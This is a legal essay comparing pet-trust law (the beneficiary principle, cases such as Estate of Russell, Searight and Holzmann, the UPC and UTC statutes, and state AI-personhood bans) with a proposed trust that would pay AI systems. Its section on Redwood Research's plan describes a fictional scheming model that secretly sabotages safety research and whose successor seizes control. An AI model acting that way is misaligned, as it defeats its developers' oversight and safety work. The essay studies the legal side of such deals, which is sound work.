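# Pet-trust law as a model for trusts that pay AI systems

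## Why a trust for an animal or an AI has no one to enforce it

A pet trust is a legal arrangement in which one person sets aside money for an animal's care and another person holds the money and spends it on the animal. Almost every American state has a statute that makes these arrangements binding, although an animal can neither own property nor sue. A few AI safety researchers now propose something similar for AI systems: a fund, held by people, that would pay an AI for cooperating with its developer. Such a fund, called an AI compensation trust here, has a problem that courts first faced in trusts for animals. If the people holding the money keep it, the beneficiary cannot sue them.

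### What a trust is

A trust divides the ownership of property between a trustee and a beneficiary. The settlor, who creates the trust, transfers the property to the trustee. The trustee becomes its legal owner and can sign cheques and sell shares, but must use the property for the beneficiary. The beneficiary holds what lawyers call the equitable title. *The Statutory Pet Trust* (Aflatooni, 2011) lists four things that a trust must have, which are a settlor, some property, a trustee and a beneficiary.

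Suppose a woman gives a bank $50,000 to pay for her grandson's schooling. If the bank moves the money into its own accounts, the grandson can sue, and a judge can order the bank to put it back. He need not have signed or paid for anything. If he is six, a guardian sues for him. He can sue even if his grandmother has died, because the right belongs to him.

Without the grandson, nobody has that right. Courts in England and America therefore insisted that a private trust is valid only if some identifiable person can enforce it, a rule lawyers call the beneficiary principle. Its classic statement comes from an English case of 1804, *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, where the judge, William Grant, said of trusts other than charities that "there must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance." If nobody can call a trustee to account, the trustee can do anything with the property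 and therefore owns it. The settlor wanted a trust but has, in effect, made a gift to the trustee, so courts preferred to declare the arrangement void and return the property.

A charitable trust does not need a beneficiary to enforce it because the Attorney General is responsible for doing so, an arrangement that ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* calls somewhat artificial. A gift to an animal shelter is charitable, but Beyer's *Pet Animals* (2000) found that courts consistently refuse to treat the upkeep of specific animals as charity, since it does not benefit the community at large.

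### Why an animal does not qualify

The most obvious obstacle is that an animal is property. As Beyer puts it, one piece of property cannot hold title to another, so a legacy "to my dog" has no recipient. Naming the dog as the beneficiary of a trust does not solve this, because equitable title also needs an owner.

An animal also cannot sue. A six-year-old cannot sue either, but a guardian can assert the child's rights. At common law (judge-made law, as opposed to statutes), an animal had no claim against a trustee for a guardian to assert.

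The remaining obstacle is the rule against perpetuities, which keeps people from tying up property for generations. A future interest in property is valid only if, should it take effect at all, it must do so within twenty-one years of the death of someone who was alive when the settlor created it (a "life in being"). Suppose a man leaves $10,000 to feed his tortoise for as long as it lives, with the rest to go to whichever of his descendants are alive when it dies. The tortoise might live another 120 years, and by then everyone who was alive at the man's death could have been dead for much longer than twenty-one years. The gift to the descendants therefore fails at once, even if the tortoise dies the following week, because the test is whether the gift could take effect too late. The gift would be valid if he had written "for as long as my daughter lives", because his daughter would be a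 life in being. Courts came to apply the same limit to how long a trustee may spend money on an animal.

In 1932, in *In re Kelly*, an Irish court considered whether an animal could be the life in being. The judge thought it "absurd" to measure the period by carp or tortoises, which might live for over a hundred years, and would not assume that a dog or a butterfly must die within twenty-one years of its owner. The owner had left £100 to pay £4 a year for each of his four dogs, so the money would have run out in about six years. According to Beyer, the court upheld the trust for the dogs by treating it as lasting at most twenty-one years, but struck down the gift of whatever remained.

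### Roxy, Trixie, Riley and Shaun

Beyer sorts American law on gifts to animals into three positions: void, tolerated but unenforceable, and enforceable. These positions overlap in time. Kentucky's highest court upheld a $1,000 gift for a dog named Dick in 1923, with the help of a state statute on gifts for humane purposes, while a California court struck down a gift to a dog in 1968.

Thelma Russell made the California gift in a will she wrote on a small card in 1957. She left "everything I own Real & Personal to Chester H. Quinn & Roxy Russell", and on the back gave a ten-dollar gold piece and some diamonds to her niece, Georgia. Quinn was a close friend who had lived on her property for more than twenty-five years. Roxy was her Airedale. When Russell died in 1965, the niece, her only heir at law, objected that California's list of those who could take under a will did not include dogs.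 The trial judge sided with Quinn, reading the will as leaving him everything, along with a non-binding wish that he look after the dog.

In *Estate of Russell* (1968), a majority of the Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment. Russell had left equal shares to Quinn and her dog Roxy, and a dog could not inherit. The justices could not treat the words as a gift to Quinn in trust for Roxy, because nothing on the card put an enforceable duty on Quinn or said who should have the property when the trust ended. Roxy's half was therefore void and went to Russell's niece, Georgia. Russell had written in her address book that Quinn should not let Georgia have "one penny of my place", but the justices said the trial judge should have excluded Quinn's evidence of her wishes. Roxy had died in 1958 and Russell had replaced her with a second dog of the same name, but this made no difference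 because a gift to a dog was void whether the dog was alive or not.

George Searight of Wayne County, Ohio, wrote a better-drafted will. He left his dog Trixie to Florence Hand and told his executor to deposit $1,000 and pay Hand 75 cents a day for Trixie's keep while the dog lived. Any money left over was to go to whichever of five named people were still living. Searight died in 1948, Hand took the dog, and the executor began to pay. The state tax department sought inheritance tax on the money and argued, among other things, that the gift was invalid.

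The Court of Appeals of Ohio accepted in *In re Searight's Estate* (1950) that a trust normally fails if no beneficiary can demand an accounting from the trustee. It then followed the textbooks and the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, in recognizing an exception. If the purpose is specific, lawful and not capricious, a court will let a willing trustee carry it out. Lawyers call this an honorary trust because it binds only the trustee's conscience. A trustee who refuses cannot keep the money, which returns to the settlor or the settlor's estate under a resulting trust.

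That left the rule against perpetuities, since Searight had tied the payments to the life of a dog. The judges calculated that at 75 cents a day, $1,000 would run out in three years and 238⅓ days. Even with interest at 6 per cent, which they thought a high rate, it would last only four years and 57½ days, well within the permitted period. This reasoning was ingenious, but it worked because the sum was small. At the same daily rate, about $5,750 would have lasted twenty-one years without interest, and the calculation would no longer have resolved the problem. The tax department also lost, because Ohio taxed property that passed to a "person, institution or corporation", and Trixie was none of these. Hand did owe tax on the dog itself, which the parties had valued at $5.

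A Florida case shows how little an honorary trust guarantees. Marie Holzmann left $25,000 to a friend, Jo Ellen Phillips, for the care and shelter of her two dogs, Riley and Shaun. Two days after Holzmann died, according to a newspaper report that Aflatooni cites, her family decided to have a vet put the dogs down. The dogs were ten years old, and Holzmann's mother called the decision merciful because they had been so close to her daughter. The judges who heard the later dispute say only that the dogs were put down for health reasons "shortly after" the death. Phillips kept the money, regarding it as a gift to her, and Holzmann's parents went to court to get it back.

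In *Jo Ellen Phillips v. The Estate of Marie M. Holzmann* (1998), a Florida appeals court ruled for the estate. It held that Holzmann had meant the money for the dogs, not for Phillips, and had created an honorary trust, which is "not a true trust". Once there were no dogs to spend the money on, Phillips held it for the estate.

Aflatooni uses the case to illustrate how unenforceable honorary trusts are. The example is imperfect because Phillips never refused to look after the dogs, but it does show how unprotected the animals were. Nobody in the courtroom represented Riley and Shaun, the family that decided the dogs should die also asked for the money, and the only legal question left was which humans should have it.

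Legislation made pet trusts enforceable. The commission that drafts model laws for the states added a pet-trust provision to its Uniform Probate Code in 1990 and another to its Uniform Trust Code in 2000. By 2011, Aflatooni counted forty-six states, plus the District of Columbia, with pet-trust statutes. Florida has had one since 2006. Under the text that the Florida Senate publishes, the settlor may name a person to enforce the trust, and a court may appoint one if the settlor has not. Ohio courts have had a similar power since January 2007, under a statute that animallaw.info reproduces. The animal still owns nothing and cannot sue, but this person, the enforcer, can go to court over the money.

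### A foundation for an AI

AI systems are not legal persons either. *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, sets out a plan that starts from this fact. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in June 2025. A schemer is, roughly, an AI system that secretly pursues goals other than those its developer intended. An early schemer is one too weak to have even a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future.

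Their illustration is a fictional model of 2028, CoCo-Q, which does most of the software engineering at an AI company. It occasionally sabotages safety research where nobody will notice. It expects a takeover attempt to fail, so it never makes one. Its successor tries and succeeds. The three think a bargain with CoCo-Q might have prevented this. CoCo-Q could expect to be obsolete soon, with no assurance that its successor would share its goals, so it had little to gain by waiting. The company needed to know that CoCo-Q was misaligned, which security holes it had found, and what work it had secretly sabotaged, and only CoCo-Q could tell it. If the AI's wants took few resources to satisfy, both sides could benefit.

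The AI has to confess before the company pays, and the company may then refuse. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off because neither side can commit itself to keeping an agreement, and the three see the same problem here. By default the AI will not remember the negotiation. A human employee could sue for breach of contract, but CoCo-Q could not.

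Redwood Research proposes putting a third party between the developer and the AI. The developer donates money to a foundation, earmarked for the interests of that particular AI, and a board of trustees represents those interests, short of doing anything illegal or dangerous to humanity. The developer also trains the AI on documents about the deal so that it knows of the deal in other conversations. As evidence accumulates that the AI is keeping its side of the deal, the AI and the trustees may spend some of the money, perhaps on computing time for the AI to reflect on its values or on a cause it favours. Most of the money would stay invested in escrow, out of both parties' reach, until the world had settled down after the arrival of advanced AI. By then, investigators would have much better tools for reading an AI's motives and could work out from the records whether it had ever cheated.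 The foundation might also have to ensure that someone stored the AI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Making deals with early schemers* pointed out that an AI may doubt whether the payment mechanism will last through the long wait, which would make early payment worth much more to it, and that early payment also builds trust in the scheme.

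The foundation's main attraction is that the AI has to trust the trustees and not the company, but someone still has to hold the trustees to their word. Redwood Research wants to use the law as far as possible, but admits that "the legal system isn't set up for this" and expects enforcement to be hard. Its fallback is to choose trustees who care about the mission. A footnote adds that the United States may not be the best jurisdiction and that there should be some legal recourse if the board betrays the AI.

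Without anyone who can enforce it in court, the arrangement is effectively an honorary trust, like the one in *Searight*. Beyer's complaint about honorary trusts, that they depend entirely on the reliability of the person the owner picks, applies in full. Calling the arrangement a foundation does not obviously help. A foundation can be a corporation, which needs no beneficiary to exist, but somebody must still have the right to sue its directors. The Attorney General could sue if it were a charity, but courts do not regard a fund for one particular dog as charitable, and a fund for the interests of one particular AI seems no more likely to qualify.

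One way to close this enforcement gap would be to give AI systems some legal rights of their own. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes the law professor Peter Salib, who would let them hold property and make contracts, as corporations do, and Redwood's Alexa Pan, who thinks such rights would make deals easier to enforce but are not strictly necessary. Any such change would meet strong opposition. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting personhood to AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. Even Alexander and Simon (2026), who argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that AI rights are compatible with safety, treat AI persons as hypothetical. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, avoids the question through contracts with human intermediaries, whose rights courts already protect. A trust also avoids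 it, since the pet-trust statutes did not have to make animals legal persons.

### How far the two cases match

The problems that troubled the courts in the dog cases also apply to an AI. Neither a dog nor an AI is a legal person, so a developer that simply credited money to an AI would repeat Thelma Russell's mistake. An AI would also depend entirely on the humans who hold the money, as a dog does. The rule in *Holzmann* would be worse for an AI than it was for the dogs. Under that rule, the fund would go back to the settlor if the trustees would not spend it or if there were no longer an AI to spend it on. Here the settlor is the developer, whose promise the fund was supposed to guarantee and who very likely also decides whether the AI keeps running.

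The biggest difference is that the AI earns the money. George Searight wanted Trixie fed and asked nothing of her, but a developer that sets up an AI compensation trust is buying information and good behaviour, so if it fails to pay, it has broken a bargain. Whether the developer gets what it is buying also depends partly on whether the AI expects to be paid. Trixie ate her dinner whether or not anyone could compel the executor to pay for it. An AI of the kind that Redwood Research describes would weigh the chance that the money never arrives, and might well withhold the information. It would have grounds for suspicion, since developers, as Pan told Transformer, have a particular incentive to trick their AIs into revealing misalignment. A developer can raise its offer to make up for the doubt, though an implausibly generous offer is itself hard to believe. A trust that no one can enforce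 could therefore fail to get an AI to confess, even if it may be good enough for a dog with a kind keeper.

An AI can also state a preference. Transformer describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus could object to tasks it did not want to do, in some versions with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. When offered a deal, it accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf. The money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objections to Fish did, so the result is weak evidence that the model wanted the money, but better evidence that it could say where money should go.

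An animal leaves its trustee no record of what it wants. The card and address book before the court in *Russell* recorded the owner's wishes, not the dog's. An AI's wishes would be on file, perhaps in great detail, along with its own account of what the trustees had promised. The AI could not take that record to court itself, but if a person had the right to sue, it could tell that person what the trustees had failed to do.

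## The pet-trust statutes, and whether an AI could fall under them

Two model laws provided for a person who could sue to enforce a trust for a pet. They are section 2-907 of the Uniform Probate Code (UPC), which the Uniform Law Commission added in 1990 and amended in 1993, and section 408 of the Uniform Trust Code (UTC) of 2000. A model law takes effect only when a state legislature enacts it, and legislatures often change the wording.

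### The two model provisions

One section of the UPC covers two kinds of trust. Subsection (a) covers a trust for any lawful, non-charitable purpose that has no definite beneficiary, which the trustee may carry out for up to twenty-one years. Subsection (b) makes valid "a trust for the care of a designated domestic or pet animal". Judges must interpret the owner's document liberally to bring the gift within subsection (b). They must presume that the owner meant to impose a duty and not merely to express a wish, and they may consider evidence outside the document of what the owner intended.

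Those rules would have changed the argument in *Estate of Russell*. Under subsection (b), a judge could have considered Chester Quinn's evidence, which the California justices excluded, and would have started from a presumption in Roxy's favour. It is less clear whether the judge could have read the card as creating a trust for Roxy's care, since it never mentioned care.

David English, the law professor who prepared the drafts of the Uniform Trust Code (UTC), recounts its seven-year development in *The Uniform Trust Code (2000)* (2002). A study committee began work in 1993 and a drafting committee in 1994, because trust law in most states consisted of a few statutes and cases with many gaps between them. The UTC normally requires a trust to have a definite beneficiary, but it makes exceptions for charities, for the care of an animal (section 408), and for other non-charitable purposes (section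 409). In a trust for an animal, an enforcer does the job that a beneficiary would have done.

The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Trust for care of animal* (2006) reproduces the drafters' official comment beneath Pennsylvania's version of the statute. The comment describes honorary trusts under the old law as "arguably no more than powers of appointment", meaning that the trustee could spend the money on the dog but had no duty to do so. It describes trusts under sections 408 and 409 as "valid and enforceable". English notes that courts may rely on such comments when they interpret a uniform act.

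| Clause | UPC 2-907 | UTC 408 |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Valid for a "designated domestic or pet animal"; judges interpret the document liberally and may hear outside evidence | Valid for "an animal alive during the settlor's lifetime"; no special rule of interpretation |
| Term | Until no covered animal is alive; some states add a limit of 21 years | Until the animal, or the last of several, dies |
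| Enforcer | An individual whom the trust names, or whom a court appoints when an individual applies | A person whom the trust names, or whom a court appoints; anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare may ask the court to appoint or remove one |
| Accounting | None, unless the court or the trust document requires it | No special rule; the enforcer receives notices as a beneficiary would |
| Reduction | A court may cut an amount that "substantially exceeds" what the intended use requires | A court may release property whose value "exceeds" what the intended use requires |
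| Remainder | As the trust directs; otherwise to whoever takes the rest of the estate under the will, then to the heirs | As the trust directs; otherwise to the settlor if living, then to the settlor's successors in interest |

Both provisions have the same basic function, but the UPC section includes rules on interpretation and paperwork because it has to stand alone. Section 408 is part of a complete code, so other sections can cover those matters.

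### Fifty states, in two dialects

All fifty states and the District of Columbia now have a statute that an owner can use to set up a trust for a pet. The few states that Aflatooni found without a pet-trust statute in 2011 have since passed one. *Wills and Trusts*, the Animal Legal & Historical Center's online catalogue of state laws, dates Louisiana's to 2015 and Minnesota's to 2016. The total includes Idaho, although its statute does not mention pets. It allows anyone to create a "purpose trust" that has no beneficiary, provided the document names a person to enforce it, and pet owners use these trusts.

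More than half the states have adopted the UTC's wording, which allows a trust for an animal alive during the settlor's lifetime. Alaska, Colorado, Illinois, Montana, New York, Utah and others still use the UPC's wording, and Arizona has both versions. Some states have replaced an older law with the UTC text, as New Jersey did in 2016 with its 2001 statute. New Mexico enacted section 408 in 2003 but did not repeal its earlier provision until 2016.

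Legislatures have also added their own requirements. In Connecticut the owner must designate a "trust protector" to act on behalf of the animals. In Louisiana the animals must exist and be identifiable on the day the owner creates the trust, so an owner cannot provide for a future puppy. Pennsylvania amended its section in July 2024, effective 14 October. The current text differs only in punctuation from the Maine Legislature's *Trust for care of animal*, which suggests that the uniform wording still satisfies legislators more than two decades after it was drafted. None of these changes extends the statutes beyond animals.

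### An AI is not an animal, but it might be a purpose

An AI system is not a "domestic or pet animal", even if its owner treats it like one. It does not fit the UTC's broader phrase either. Section 408 applies to an animal that is "alive" and ends the trust when the animal dies, and the comment discusses animals "in gestation". The ordinary meaning of these words does not include a computer program. The section also presupposes a settlor with a lifetime, but a developer that funds an AI compensation trust will normally be a company, which does not have a lifetime.

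A sympathetic judge could try to argue by analogy, as American judges once did when they tolerated gifts to dogs alongside gifts for the upkeep of graves. But a judge applying a UTC state's law would have little reason to stretch the word "animal", because the drafters wrote section 409 for every other case.

Section 409 validates a trust for a non-charitable purpose that has no definite beneficiary. The settlor can state a specific purpose, such as tending a grave, or let the trustee choose one. As with a pet trust, the settlor or a court can appoint an enforcer, and a court can release money that the purpose does not require. The section differs from the pet provision in two ways that matter for an AI. The model text allows enforcement for only twenty-one years, though states are free to change that number. It also does not give people who care about the subject of the trust an express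 right to ask for an enforcer.

A developer might therefore write a trust "to buy computing time for" a named model, or "to support causes that the model chose". The UTC requires the purpose of any trust to be lawful, possible to achieve and consistent with public policy. The first two requirements look easy to meet as long as somebody stores the model and computing time is for sale. A court might object to a purpose it found absurd, since the *Searight* judges accepted only purposes that were not capricious. A company that funds a trust to obtain information about sabotage has a more obvious reason than most people who leave money to maintain a grave.

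Companies already use purpose trusts for serious ends. The AI company Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the company's directors, as a purpose trust in Delaware. The trust exists to influence how humans run the company and does nothing for the models, but it shows that an AI developer's lawyers were willing to rely on a trust without ordinary beneficiaries.

The state matters a good deal more for an AI than for a dog, because legislatures have been less uniform about purposes than about pets:

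- Idaho's general statute does not depend on what the purpose is, so an AI would come under the same words that protect a pet.
- Delaware never adopted the UTC, but section 3556 of its trust law validates a trust for any declared purpose that is possible to attain, and does not impose the twenty-one-year limit.
- California has a detailed pet statute with an enforcer. For other non-charitable purposes, section 15211 of its Probate Code merely allows the trustee to perform the trust for twenty-one years, whether or not anyone can enforce it.
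- New York legislated for pets and wrote no general provision to go with it.

Under California's rule, an AI would be in roughly the same position as Riley and Shaun were in Florida in 1998. Several of the largest AI developers are based in California, so a developer that used its home state's law could end up with the honorary trust it was trying to avoid. But a settlor can usually choose which state's law governs a trust, and a developer with good lawyers would presumably pick a state with a strong purpose-trust statute.

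### Crawford's case for permitting these trusts and limiting them

Bridget Crawford, a law professor at Pace University in New York, has considered a different kind of AI trust, one that would keep an AI companion running after its user's death. An AI companion is a chatbot that a person talks to as a friend or partner. In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, published in June, Crawford (2026) concludes that current law "most likely" permits trusts for the perpetual maintenance of such companions. She groups them with trusts for animals, for cryopreserved remains and for non-charitable purposes in general.

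Crawford's argument depends on what the beneficiary principle was for. She thinks the rule never had a unified theory behind it and was a way of ensuring that someone with a legal claim would keep an eye on the trustee. If she is right, a trust without a beneficiary can serve the rule's purpose so long as somebody else supervises the trustee, and the growing number of purpose trusts is a reasonable response to the limits of the old doctrine. If one instead reads the rule as a moral commitment that private trusts should exist to make human lives better, a trust for a chatbot violates it however well somebody supervises the trustee.

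William Grant's words in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* support her, and so do the pet statutes, which supplied an enforcer without changing the legal status of dogs. Her "most likely" is still sensible, given the word "perpetual", because an enforcer could not keep a companion running forever in a state that kept the twenty-one-year limit in section 409.

Crawford criticizes the trusts she thinks the law allows. She argues that trust law has moved from protecting beneficiaries towards giving settlors whatever they want, and that this displaces people who hold rights, gives trustees more discretion, and raises questions about who loses the money. She would rename purpose trusts and put them in a separate category, with stricter duties for trustees, more oversight, and limits on how long the trusts last and how much property anyone can dedicate to them.

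Half of this programme would help an AI compensation trust. Stricter duties and closer oversight would make a developer's promise easier for an AI to believe. Time limits and caps would make it harder to believe, because Redwood Research's plan depends on a long escrow and perhaps on a generous offer. Crawford's worry about settlors also looks different when the settlor is buying something. A widower who endows a chatbot takes money from his heirs to please himself, whereas a developer that pays an AI to confess gets the confession in return, and the shareholders who bear the cost also benefit from the deal.

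Crawford's *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (2026) discusses embryos, which some states may come to treat as beneficiaries in their own right as fetal personhood laws spread. Legislators may enlarge the class of persons this way and leave trustees to work out the consequences. Several legislatures have instead excluded AI from that class.

### The states that deny personhood to AI

Idaho was the first state to deny AI personhood by statute. Since July 2022 its code has provided that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces the history of that law and of Utah's 2024 law. AI was not the main target of either law. The Idaho sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told senators that the agriculture industry had raised the issue with her, and the Utah sponsor, Walt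 Brooks, complained about environmentalists who used personhood "as a weapon".

Utah's statute is the more careful of the two. It provides that "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" an AI, and it defines governmental entities to include courts and the legislature. It defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual". The second half of that definition rules out the corporate-style rights that Peter Salib would give to AI systems. An animal-rights group challenged the statute in January 2025, but a trial court dismissed the case that May, ruling that it could not properly decide it.

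Tennessee joined them in April 2026. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) redefined "person" throughout the state's code so that the term "does not include artificial intelligence, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware". In the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors pointed to companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and to candidates who had tried to run chatbots for office. The bill became Public Chapter 781, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849* (2025).

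*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), by Tony Rost, who runs The Harder Problem, gives a higher count of at least nine states that have introduced or enacted such laws. Rost includes North Dakota, but Liebman found that the legislature there removed the ban before passing the bill and left a general definition of "person". Rost objects that legislators are settling a scientific question without an expiry date or a way to review the answer. For trusts, the narrower question of what the laws forbid matters more.

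None of the three statutes mentions trusts, and the operative words quoted here do not mention property, but they affect it indirectly. Owning property is one of a person's legal rights, so a Utah court could not treat an AI as the owner of a bank account or of the equitable title to a trust fund. Idaho's ban is in a chapter on the parties to civil lawsuits, and its clearest effect is to stop an AI from suing. Tennessee has enacted the UTC, which defines a beneficiary as a person with an interest in the trust, so an AI there cannot be a beneficiary in the ordinary sense.

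Some bills go further. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* would have prevented AI systems from "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including financial accounts. It died when the legislature adjourned in 2026, according to Ungovr, which tracks state AI bills. Ohio's House Bill 469 would also prohibit AI systems from owning property, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), written for the state's legislators. In November, Trau's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported that the state would probably not pass AI legislation this year. A bill in Oklahoma passed the House by 94 votes to 2 and then stalled in the Senate, though its sponsor hopes to revive some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026).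 In September, Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel announced a similar proposal. It would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

### Whether a purpose trust escapes

A purpose trust should be valid under current laws, because it gives the AI nothing that those laws deny it. The trust document refers to the AI only to describe how the trustee must spend the money, much as a trust for the upkeep of a grave refers to the grave.

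Pet trusts are the best evidence that providing for something through a trustee does not amount to recognising it as a person. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to nonhuman animals in the same sentences that deny it to AI, yet both states still have the statutes that owners use for pet trusts. Utah's pet section even requires judges to presume that an owner meant to create a binding duty. If providing for a dog through a trustee amounted to recognising the dog as a person, Utah's ban would have overridden its own pet-trust law, since it applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". It seems unlikely that the legislature meant to repeal a popular statute this way. Some of the legislators who voted for the ban also distinguished protection from personhood. Representative Norm Thurston said during the hearings that Utah already had "ways and tools" to protect animals, and Senator Michael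 Kennedy thought the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake substantive protection without making it a person. These committee remarks do not bind a court, but they are consistent with the text of the ban.

The argument depends on the AI having no rights under the trust, and Redwood Research's plan puts this in doubt by giving the AI a say in the spending. If the document required the trustees to follow the AI's instructions, a Utah judge might treat that as a legal right. Liebman explains that on the orthodox theory a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, so even one enforceable right could make the AI a legal person. On the rival "bundle" theory, personhood is a cluster of such rights and duties, and a single power to direct spending would probably not be enough. A cautious drafter would avoid the dispute by requiring the trustees to consult the AI and letting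 only the enforcer complain if they ignored it.

A law like Missouri's failed bill would be much more dangerous. The bill would have attributed "all assets and proprietary interests generated, managed, or otherwise associated with AI" to the people or organisations responsible for the AI. Read literally, this could include a fund that exists for the sake of a particular model, although a court might limit it to property that an AI had produced or handled. On the literal reading, the money would belong to the developer again, and the enforcer would be suing over a fund that the trustees now held only for the developer's purposes.

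## How long the trust lasts, for an animal and for an AI model

Where the personhood laws do not affect a purpose trust, the trust must still exist when the AI's payment is due. A developer might prefer the lifetime term of a pet trust to the fixed number of years that usually limits other purpose trusts, but would then have to decide when an AI model's life ends.

### Parrots, puppies and the owner's death

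Under UTC section 408(a), a trust can cover only animals alive during the owner's lifetime, and it ends when the last covered animal dies. If a woman with a parrot and two dogs dies in 2027, her trust runs until all three are dead, but her trustee cannot add a kitten born in 2029. UPC section 2-907(b) also ends the trust when no covered animal is alive, but it sets no cutoff date for adding animals.

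According to Aflatooni, the UPC's 1990 text ended a pet trust after twenty-one years or when the last covered animal died, whichever came first. The drafters removed the twenty-one-year cap in 1993. The cap rarely mattered to dogs and cats, few of which live that long. But Glassman (2010) notes in *Making Pet Trusts Instruments of Settlors and Not of Courts* that camels can live for more than fifty years and parrots for more than seventy. Under the cap, a young parrot that outlived its owner by sixty years would have spent the last thirty-nine with nobody able to make the trustee pay for its food. The owner could have left the remaining money to the parrot's keeper when the term ended, but the keeper would then have been free to spend it on something else.

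Some states kept a cap for longer. New York repealed its twenty-one-year limit in 2010, and New Jersey's lasted until the state replaced its statute in 2016. Aflatooni wrote in 2011 that Iowa ended a pet trust after twenty-one years and Washington after 150, while Texas measured the term by human lives, including those of people the owner had named in the document. He also lists Arizona as having a ninety-year cap on pet trusts, but this looks like a misreading. The Arizona Legislature's *Honorary trusts; trusts for pets; conditions* applies the ninety years to trusts for other non-charitable purposes, and the next subsection lets a pet trust run until no living animal is covered.

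Legislators could accept this exception to the rule against perpetuities because every animal dies, and even a trust for a parrot ties up property for only about one human lifetime. A trust that also covers the animal's descendants might never end. The 1990 text allowed trusts for an animal "and the animal's offspring", and the 1993 amendments removed those words too, but the new text still set no cutoff for adding animals. In 2008, analysts for the California Senate's judiciary committee warned that a bill using the UPC wording could let a trust for a pet and its progeny last forever. Legislators amended the bill so that no animals can be added after the owner dies.

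Other states also cover animals in gestation when the owner dies. South Carolina's statute covers animals "alive or in gestation during the settlor's lifetime". Colorado's covers offspring in gestation when the parent animal first becomes entitled to the money, normally at the owner's death. Both rules cover the puppies a dog is carrying when its owner dies, but not any puppies those puppies later have.

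### The housekeeper's black cat

A lifetime term ends when one particular animal dies, so somebody has to be able to tell that animal from others. Glassman, who takes the story from one of Beyer's papers, describes a San Francisco cat owner who did not provide for this. The owner left a black cat to a housekeeper and also made the housekeeper the trustee. After the housekeeper gave inconsistent answers about the cat's age, the authorities discovered that she had replaced it twice to keep drawing money from the trust.

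Glassman suggests that the owner could have had the cat microchipped and instructed a trust protector, of the kind Connecticut requires, to confirm its identity every few years. The chip alone would have done little here, because only the housekeeper was in a position to read it.

A failure to identify the animals can also end a trust too early. In *Hahn v. Estate of Stange*, a 2008 Texas case that Aflatooni discusses, a woman had left money for the care of her cats, "numbering ten, and any more that may come along". Witnesses could point to only one cat that might have been hers. The trust failed, and the money went to the people who took the rest of her estate, although some of the ten cats may well have been alive. Washington's statute would have helped a little, since it accepts any description by which people can readily identify the animals, but it would not have helped anyone find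 them.

### When a model's life is over

Under section 408, the owner's death closes the list of animals a trust can cover. If a developer copied the section with "AI model" in place of "animal", the list might never close, because a company has no natural lifetime. A company may last a century and release several models a year, and every one of them would be "alive during the settlor's lifetime". A trust meant for one model would gradually become a trust for all of them. A drafter can avoid this by naming one model or by closing the list on the day the developer funds the trust.

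It is harder to say when the model itself has died. One candidate is retirement, when its developer stops offering it. Anthropic's customer page *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one that "is no longer available for use", and requests to it fail. The company retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026 and may retire Claude Fable 5.2 as early as November 2027. It gives customers at least sixty days' notice.

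A trust that ended at the model's retirement could therefore end within a year or two of its release, long before any payout deferred until the world is more stable. The developer would also choose the retirement date and, unless the trust document said otherwise, get back whatever money was left. Marie Holzmann's family were in a similar position over her dogs and may have acted out of kindness, but a developer can hardly ask an AI that distrusts it to assume the same of its motives.

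Retirement also does not destroy a model. Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve, for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", the weights of every model it has publicly released. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses significantly inside the company from then on, which matters here because Redwood Research's fictional CoCo-Q did its work inside the company that built it. Anthropic hopes eventually to make old models available again. Unlike a dead animal, a retired model can run again exactly as it did before, as long as someone has the weights and suitable computers.

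Anthropic's practice does not quite fit its definition. The company retired Claude Opus 3, the model that Greenblatt and Fish had offered donations, on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still talk to the model, and programmers can apply for access. Anthropic interviews models before it retires them, and Opus 3 expressed a wish in its interview to keep sharing its "musings". The company gave it a newsletter and promised weekly essays for at least three months. An AI compensation trust that paid for computing time could have kept spending money for Opus 3 well after its official retirement.

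OpenAI's GPT-4o would have given an enforcer even more trouble. The company withdrew the model around the release of GPT-5, restored it after subscribers complained, and then removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that nothing would change at that point in the API, the service through which programmers use its models, and wrote on its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, that GPT-4o would remain available through the API. A trust that lasted "until GPT-4o is retired" might have ended at the first withdrawal, at the second, or at neither, because programmers could still use the model.

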